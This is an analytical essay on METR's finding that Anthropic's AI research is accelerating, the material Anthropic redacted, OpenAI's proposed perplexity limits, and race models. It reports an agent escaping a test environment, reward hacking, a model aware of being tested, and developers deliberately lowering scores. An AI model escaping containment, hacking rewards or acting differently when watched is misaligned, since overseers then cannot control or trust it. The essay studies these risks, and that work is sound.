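The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. In that case, competitors' scores would make them look closer to Anthropic than they are.

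Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a multiplier near 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR also warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were becoming saturated and that progress in the earlier period might have been unusually slow.

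That last worry looks fairly weak. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on Epoch's index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, near the start of METR's comparison period. So Anthropic's recent progress is fast even compared with a period when the industry had already sped up.

### Why public models suggest less

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that, judging only by the models Anthropic has released, scores might have jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. A single jump could come from one good idea, while a steeper trend means that Anthropic is now consistently improving its models faster.

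The unreleased models are the main evidence for the steeper trend, because their scores kept rising quickly after the jump. Including the latest of them raised an earlier estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. To plot unreleased models alongside released ones, METR could use the date when most Anthropic employees got access to them.

The two explanations can also be combined. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted the data quite well. If the new trend starts ten weeks later, to allow time for Mythos to affect research, it is 1.69 times as steep. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

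A rival that watched only Anthropic's releases would have known that the company had made a big advance, but would have had much less reason to think that Anthropic's research was speeding up.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but was very unsure. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

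In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI 2027 forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took these figures to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which they had not expected until well after 2026. One way to get their figure is to assume that the causes multiply. A doubling then splits into a factor of 2^0.8 (about 1.74) from AI and 2^0.2 (about 1.15) from everything else.

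Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple every year, making two years of progress in one requires an 81-fold combined gain. If computing power still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that efficiency would have to improve two to three times as fast as normal.

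Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally:

research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling output with the same computing power then takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. She raises her estimate to about ten times, because researchers use up the easier discoveries sooner when they work faster. Anthropic's employees informally report that AI now speeds up their work about 12-fold.

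The match is encouraging, but neither number is reliable. Cotra says hers could be substantially too high or too low. Staff estimates have problems too. METR (2026) criticised the wording and small sample of the survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and noted that people struggle to judge such effects accurately.

Anthropic itself had once estimated that AI's effect on productivity would have to be about ten times what it was then seeing to double progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that making researchers work 40 times as fast would do much more than double progress. If that is right, Anthropic was closer to a doubling than its own estimate implied.

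### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the report that was not already public. METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR wrote that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

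METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra adds that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up are missing, and dprkay found a redaction in one of the quotations from researchers. Together, these accounts give the following picture:

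| Subject | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Scores on the combined index, including those of unreleased models | Key intermediate measures and estimates of progress in algorithms |
| AI's share of the speed-up | A guess of about 80% | The reasons for the guess |
| Obstacles to further acceleration | METR saw none | Details of possible bottlenecks |
| Future models | Researchers' general impression that AI may soon contribute more on its own | Forecasts |
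| Interviews | Quotations from 11 researchers | A cause other than AI that one researcher favoured |

The public can mostly read what happened, but not why. The published index doesn't include the redacted cause, which a competitor might be able to copy, or Anthropic's bottlenecks, which a competitor could avoid or spend money on earlier.

Anthropic had done something similar before. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump with Mythos Preview, quotes the company as saying that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. Anthropic would not say what the researchers had discovered, calling the details "research-sensitive". Competitors could see from the scores that a large advance was possible, but they had to work out for themselves how to achieve it.

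METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had redacted from its February risk report. METR also saw a private supplement that included results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of faster research.

### What the redactions imply about rivals

If Anthropic will publish its scores but not its training data and research records, it presumably thinks the data and records would help rivals more. This agrees with Cotra's earlier comment to 80,000 Hours that companies are relaxed about benchmark results but hide how quickly they are finding better algorithms. METR normally keeps scores for unreleased models secret, but Anthropic allowed it to publish them under labels such as "Model 2".

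*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published a month later on 4 December, was an exception. It gave the trend in Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, noted that companies rarely share such data. Anthropic therefore does not consider every training metric too useful to rivals to publish.

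The exception still fits a narrower version of the inference. A loss curve shows how good a developer's models have become but not how the developer improved them, so it is more like a benchmark score than a description of a training method. Kaplan also said he was responding in kind to OpenAI, which had published its own curve in November, and a company gives up less by disclosing something when a competitor has already disclosed the same thing.

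But some of the redacted material consists of results, such as an estimate of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving. A rival might use this estimate to decide how much to spend on algorithms or to judge how far behind it is, even though it cannot copy a method from it. That would be a reason to keep the number private, but Anthropic might equally have removed it for reasons that had little to do with rivals.

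The planned share sale is one such reason. A company preparing to sell shares has to be careful about forecasts, because investors may rely on them. Another is ordinary caution: Anthropic could redact whatever it liked with little harm to itself, so a reviewer who was unsure about a passage had good reason to remove it.

Fear of helping rivals explains very little in the case of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly exceed two, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 using one of the report's indicators. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

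A competitor would learn nothing about how to train a model from "about two" instead of "less than two". Anthropic may have wanted to avoid alarming people, or may have chosen the most cautious wording it could defend. A developer's silence is not always evidence that the missing information would help a rival.

The stated reason probably still explains much of what Anthropic cut from METR's report, especially the material on what caused the company's progress. Similar assessments of OpenAI and Google DeepMind would be a good test. If those companies removed the same kinds of evidence without a share sale approaching, competition would be the more likely explanation. Anthropic could also help settle the question by releasing the redacted passages once its methods were out of date.

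For public benchmarks, the case suggests that a leading developer does not expect to lose much by letting rivals see its scores. It is weaker evidence about releasing the tasks themselves, which a follower can use for training, because Anthropic was not deciding whether to publish any. The report may also have helped rivals, in a way no redaction could prevent, by showing every developer that a company can roughly double its rate of progress without faster growth in training compute, and that AI probably caused most of the speedup.

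### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not read the full version, called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its safety threshold for AI research, which is met when progress has doubled and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

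In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. Its promise to hold back development applies if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. METR assessed only Anthropic, so its report shows that the company is speeding up, but not whether its lead over competitors is growing.

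Before the report, the most bullish forecaster on Lifland's team gave a 50% chance that a company would be able to replace all its human researchers with AI before 2029. Every forecaster on the team now expects this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Even under the team's most aggressive model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

Lifland and colleagues also warn that China could probably steal the training recipe for such an AI, and perhaps the model itself. If so, redacting a report would do little to protect Anthropic's lead over a competitor that had the stolen material.

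In 2023, Paul Christiano argued that publishing more about AI agents would reduce risk. He now wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he thinks METR's report is strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The speed-up so far rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent even a doubling, though the shortage could still become a serious obstacle later.

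How far ahead a leader can get also depends on Davidson's distinction. A developer with better unreleased models can pull away from its rivals if AI labour alone can keep speeding up research, but a follower with as many chips has a much better chance of keeping up if research has to wait for experiments to run.

### Doubts about the estimate

Some of the doubts are about what caused the speed-up. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. dprkay guesses that the number of people working on capabilities is growing by 1.5 to two times a year.

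New training methods might also explain part of Anthropic's recent gains. The acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 nearly doubled the speed of progress, even though AI did much less AI research then. It roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning. The redacted evidence could show how much of Anthropic's gains came from a similar change in methods.

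Other doubts concern the index. dprkay points out that the errors are large and that the apparent acceleration may be noise that matches people's expectations. Benchmarks and models also influence each other, because researchers design new tests around tasks that current models do poorly on, and developers train models to do better on them. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) accepts that the central finding is significant but thinks it is unclear how well it applies to more complex work.

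METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up is harder for outsiders to assess than its estimate of the speed-up itself. They can redraw the chart and argue about the slope, but they have to trust METR on the role of AI. METR acknowledged that the public was relying on its judgment more than METR would like.

Mowshowitz therefore wants Congress to read the full report. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic, but he also praises the company for allowing the investigation and would accept the redactions if it could not have happened without them. Legislators could examine the evidence in private without giving it to competitors. They would probably need technical advisers to understand it, because METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

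### Other ways to measure automation

In September 2026, while METR was still working on its assessment, Anthropic proposed that developers publish more about their research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three measurements: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. It also gives Anthropic's current figures.

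These measurements show how far AI research has been automated more directly than any benchmark does. If AI does more of a company's research every month, that research is being automated, whatever the test scores are. Anthropic has also shared a graph of how the share of research tasks at different levels of automation has changed. Lifland and colleagues extend the trend and project that AI able to replace all of a company's researchers will arrive in late 2027.

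Published figures of this kind reveal little about a developer's methods, but they could still become targets. A developer that wanted to impress investors could raise AI's share of the work by assigning it many small tasks, even if research went no faster. Companies might also count tasks differently, which would make their figures as hard to compare as their safety thresholds.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up each researcher have a different weakness. They depend heavily on people's impressions. Redwood's author thinks better evidence would be hard but possible to get, and expects credible measurements to change the minds of people who doubt that very capable AI is near.

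Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as these. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he also supports independent evaluators with employee-like access. If several teams studied the same confidential records and reached the same conclusion, the public would have more reason to believe it, and rivals would still not see the evidence.

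This would work only if the evaluators could see what they needed. Anthropic's September figures covered how it divided its computing power, but METR never got to finish checking how much went to safety. Fear of helping competitors is not an obvious reason for dropping that check, since METR could have kept the details confidential and published only whether Anthropic's account was accurate.

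## A shared measure as a limit on capability

Rival developers can also use a shared measure to set common limits on how capable their models may become. Each company's safety thresholds bind only that company, so a developer that stops at its own may fall behind one that continues. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on common limits and suggested one number for measuring capability. Anthropic replied with its own figures and argued that the number would make a poor limit.

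### Slowing down together

In July 2026, staff at several leading developers signed a statement about the pace of AI research. It said that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to coordinate do not yet exist. According to The Decoder, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the problem in its headline. In a prisoner's dilemma, two developers may both prefer a slower race, but each does better by not slowing down, whatever the other does. A developer might accept a limit it would never adopt alone if it could see that its rivals were keeping to the same limit, which requires a measure they all trust.

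Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. OpenAI says that stopping alone came "at a real competitive cost". In the same month, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's view in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that developers need shared standards for when to slow down or stop.

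### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

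Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, turned this into a broader proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where this limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

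To measure perplexity, a developer gives the model a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

If a passage has three tokens and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. The exponential of their average, 1.39, is 4, which is the model's perplexity on the passage. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

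Developers usually report the loss, which is the average before taking the exponential. OpenAI has published losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model it had not released, measured on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. At the recent rate of 0.156 a year, the loss would take about ten weeks to fall from GPT-6.2 Astra's level to the unreleased model's, so a limit near the level of today's models would soon take effect.

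Perplexity has advantages over a benchmark. It summarises a broad range of abilities, does not saturate easily, and may give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. A developer can also measure it after pretraining, before the riskier stage of reinforcement learning begins.

### Anthropic's figures

Kaplan replied on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December. The Chinese news article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) gives the figures from his charts. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

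| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

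*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Anthropic and OpenAI each used their own data and units, so only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable. Anthropic's much lower losses therefore do not mean that its models are better.

The index allows a rougher comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on it, three points below Fable 5.2 and ten below Anthropic's best unreleased model. Anthropic's unreleased models gained 10.5 points between August and November. At that pace, the three-point gap equals about four weeks of progress and the ten-point gap about three months. The three-month figure probably overstates Anthropic's lead, because it compares an unreleased model with a public one, and Anthropic had no index score for OpenAI's unreleased model. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

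Pachocki had acknowledged that publishing the losses would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. Within two weeks, Anthropic gave OpenAI a similar view of its own position. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, who suspects that the material Anthropic redacted from METR's report included equivalent scores. If so, Anthropic published scores it had recently withheld because OpenAI had published its own. The two companies have therefore learned more about each other's unreleased models from a discussion about slowing down than they usually do from public benchmarks.

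### What perplexity misses

Kaplan's first objection is that a model's loss does not change when its developer improves it with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own models are a good example:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but rose from 130 to 140.5 on the index.

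Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If this also holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

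For automated AI research, even half the usual speed of progress may be too fast. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, developers could build such a system without reaching the limit on pre-training perplexity.

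Kaplan also fears that a limit would push developers towards the more dangerous kind of training. They could start with a smaller pretrained model and compensate with very intensive reinforcement learning. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in even one can lead to reward hacking.

As evidence, 机器之心 reports, Kaplan published misalignment scores from automated tests of four recent models, where lower is better. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. This is weak support, as Kaplan partly concedes, because there are only four models and Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved well.

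OpenAI has the opposite worry. As loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so people lose one of their best ways of monitoring them. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. Neither company has strong enough evidence to show which danger is greater.

### Scoring badly on purpose

When a benchmark is used as a limit on capability rather than a target, a developer wants a low score. The usual protections for benchmarks, such as held-out test sets and checks for copied answers, prevent undeserved high scores but do not stop a company from making a strong model look weak.

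Perplexity is easy to make worse. In the earlier example, lowering the last probability from 1/8 to 1/1,000 raises the perplexity from 4 to 20, although the other two predictions are unchanged. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, because it would give some real tokens a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that trick, but companies could also change the last stage of pretraining or use a slightly different training objective, and it may be unclear whether such changes count as cheating.

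Kaplan points out that high perplexity costs a company almost nothing, since customers pay for the finished model. But to get a low score on a broad index of abilities, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. Ordinary capability tests may therefore be a better basis for a limit than perplexity, even though developers can train for them.

A limit also has to mean the same thing for every company, whereas a company trying to catch up can use a target just by watching its own score rise. Perplexity doesn't meet this requirement by itself, because it depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. If a model gives a whole passage a probability of 1/64, its perplexity is 4 when the passage has three tokens and 8 when it has two. Averaging over characters instead of tokens removes this problem, but the companies would still need to use the same text. Larsen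 and colleagues think an independent organisation could assemble a shared dataset fairly easily.

Checking the results would be harder. OpenAI could test Claude on PaperBench as a paying customer, but leading developers do not normally sell access to a model before reinforcement learning. A limit must also cover models a company uses only internally, since these may be doing its AI research. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities its developer has hidden. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, which would be a first step.

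A measure that is easier to check can still stop reflecting a model's ability. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ training operations to decide which models count as frontier models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than this, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心 reports that since June, Anthropic has wanted the figure lowered to 10²⁵. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any training run, because training methods are improving quickly.

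He would rather combine several measures. Developers would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. They might also wait some days before using a new model for capabilities research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly calls for more attention to how much of the development work AI does and how well people can monitor it. A combination would be harder to game and closer to what people fear. It would also give companies more to argue about, especially if one measure indicated that they should stop and the others did not.

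### Would developers gather just below the limit?

A limit stops the leader first, so the follower has time to catch up. Suppose again that the leader would automate AI research in month 12 and the follower in month 18. A limit halfway there would stop the leader in month 6 and the follower in month 12. Once the limit lifts, each needs six more months of work.

| Limit lifts | Leader arrives | Follower arrives | Gap | Gap if each makes up half its wait |
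|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Month 9 | Month 15 | Month 18 | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 18 | None | 3 months |
| Month 15 | Month 21 | Month 21 | None | 3 months |

If the limit lasts long enough, the developers end up level. The last column allows for an overhang like the one Christiano described for agents. Larsen and colleagues expect companies to keep finding better training methods that they cannot use until the limit lifts. The leader waits longer and can save up more improvements, so it keeps part of its lead even while the two companies' models look equally capable.

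That hidden lead would not be secure. Larsen and colleagues warn that unused methods could leak or be stolen, which would help other developers catch up. They would prefer to limit improvements in pretraining methods as well, but they still think OpenAI's proposal would be better than nothing.

A near-tie is less dangerous while the limit holds, because nobody has to give up a lead to pause. It becomes more dangerous when the limit is lifted or a company breaks it, because several developers would then start from about the same place. Each would have a stock of unused improvements and find it hard to pause alone. Anthropic's promise to wait if no competitor is close would probably no longer apply. Much therefore depends on whether the companies have better safeguards by then, and OpenAI has not said who would decide whether they do.

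A developer that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to catch up without getting any restraint in return. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Anthropic could lose six weeks or more of its lead if its competitors don't slow down too.

An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic alone would have a similar weakness, since Google or a Chinese developer could overtake both. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has at least called for regulation of the most advanced AI, as have Altman and Amodei. Mowshowitz wants Google and the other leading developers to publish their perplexity scores too, even if the numbers are not comparable at first.

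## Have published tests narrowed the gap between developers?

Developers have learned a good deal about one another from benchmarks, METR's chart and the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026. Researchers have modelled whether such knowledge makes a race safer or more dangerous, but their models take the gap between rivals as given, so only data on real developers can show whether published tests have narrowed it. So far, the data show that trailing developers can learn to score well on particular tests. They provide much less evidence that the tests have narrowed the gap in AI research as a whole.

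### When it is dangerous to know a rival's position

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes a model in which two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as advanced AI. Each state has a capability *x*, which depends partly on its wealth, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a state down, so its performance in the race is *x* − *s*. The winner then uses the technology, which succeeds with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally.

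A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival succeeds, it gets 1 − η, where η (eta) is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 1, a state considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The state with the better performance is more likely to win, but luck also matters. If the two performances are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state's chance of winning is:

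e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 99% when it is 50. In a highly decisive race, a state can therefore gain a lot by cutting a few corners.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare what happens when neither state knows any capabilities (even its own), when each knows only its own, and when each also knows its rival's. In the last case, states that discover they are far apart compete less, because the follower would probably lose anyway and the leader can be careful and still expect to win. But if they discover they are close, both may abandon precautions to get ahead.

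Whether public or private knowledge is safer depends on decisiveness (*m*). In the main example, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is safer until *m* reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. When *m* is close to zero, cutting corners hardly improves a state's chances, so neither state does it. The risk is higher if the loser can also cause a disaster, since each side then gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

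Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, had studied a similar race in which the team with the best performance always wins. This amounts to infinite decisiveness. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's level of safety depends only on its capability lead, Δ, and the enmity:

leader's safety = Δ / η, up to a maximum of 1

When enmity is 0.9, a leader that is 0.45 ahead chooses a safety level of 50%. If a published test halved that lead, the leader would choose a safety level of 25%, and the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 75%.

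Armstrong and colleagues described a "curse of too much information", but their formulas do not always make public knowledge the worst case. They give the following chances of disaster for two teams, each with a random capability between zero and a maximum:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
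| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, so a risky team wins only if both are weak. If capabilities are public, teams take risks whenever they are close, even if both are strong. As the range of capabilities widens, the two teams become less likely to both be weak than to be close.

In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that leading AI companies regularly published their results and still invested a lot in safety, contrary to what the 2013 model predicts. They think uncertainty about how to make progress explains this. They also warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

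The cold war provides examples of both effects. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. But public knowledge also started a race. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, the United States sped up its delayed programme and launched its own satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are only weak evidence for it.

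One view is that competitors probably see a race as decisive when they expect fast progress and feel sure of the technical path. By that standard, the race to automate AI research looks more decisive now than in 2023, since OpenAI has set a date for its automated researcher and METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. If the race is more decisive, publishing developers' relative positions is riskier today than when Paul Christiano argued for openness about AI agents.

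A smaller gap could also affect whether rivals can make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* models a deal in which a follower agrees to stay out of one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In the model, when the rewards of being first are high, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A test that narrowed the gap might therefore make a deal possible if the follower was far behind, but prevent one if the follower was already close.

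### From time horizons to months of lead

METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time, offer a way to estimate a lead in months. If the leader's horizon doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*) in *t* months. The lead is the time the leader needed to grow from the follower's present horizon to its own. Setting 2^(*t*/*D*) equal to the ratio of the two horizons and solving for *t* gives:

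lead in months = *D* × log₂(leader's horizon / follower's horizon)

The doubling time was about seven months in METR's original 2025 estimate and 3.6 months in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues.

| Leader's horizon divided by follower's | Lead at the 2025 rate | Lead at the late-2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2.3 months | 1.2 months |
| 1.5 | 4.1 months | 2.1 months |
| 2 | 7 months | 3.6 months |
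| 4 | 14 months | 7.2 months |

When horizons doubled every seven months, a leader with twice the follower's horizon was seven months ahead. Horizons now double every 3.6 months, so the same ratio amounts to a lead of only 3.6 months. Because faster progress alone can halve a lead in this way, a shorter lead in months is weak evidence that published tests helped the follower, unless the ratio of horizons has also fallen.

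A follower that stays exactly three months behind falls further behind in ability as progress speeds up. The leader's horizon would be 1.35 times as long as the follower's at the 2025 rate and 1.78 times as long at the late-2026 rate. Faster progress also lets a competitor gain more while the leader pauses. During a six-month pause, the competitor's horizon would grow 1.8-fold at the 2025 rate and 3.2-fold at the late-2026 rate.

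Developers' leads over their rivals may lengthen again. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a large share of spending on computing power. If progress does slow, rivals would take more months to close the same gap in capability, even with the same tests still public.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Using METR's data, Mozilla estimated that the best closed models' horizons were 1.74 times as long and doubled every 5.5 months. The closed models' lead is therefore 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or 4.4 months.

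But Mozilla also estimated that open-weight models' horizons were doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, they would catch up in about 11 months. The formula does not account for this because it uses only the leader's rate. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, published these figures in September 2026. A few new models could easily change the difference between the two rates.

Nobody has a scale on which each extra unit means the same improvement in AI. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that if ability were proportional to METR's time horizons, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress combined. He thinks test scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

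Measuring a follower's lag in calendar time requires only the order of the scores. An analyst can look up the first date on which a leader matched the follower's current score, and stretching or squeezing the scale would not change that date. This makes a lag in days more reliable than a difference in points or a ratio of horizons, as long as the test scores still distinguish the models.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

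In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, to calculate how long open-weight models took to match proprietary ones. For each major open-weight release, he found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as high.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights released | Lag at release |
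|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Mid-2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1 December 2026 | 175 days |

Llama 3.1 came out before MLE-bench, RE-Bench, PaperBench and METR's chart existed. Two years later, when all of them were public, the best open-weight model lagged the leaders at release by only a week less than Llama 3.1 had. If the tests had helped followers much more than leaders, the lag would probably have shrunk more.

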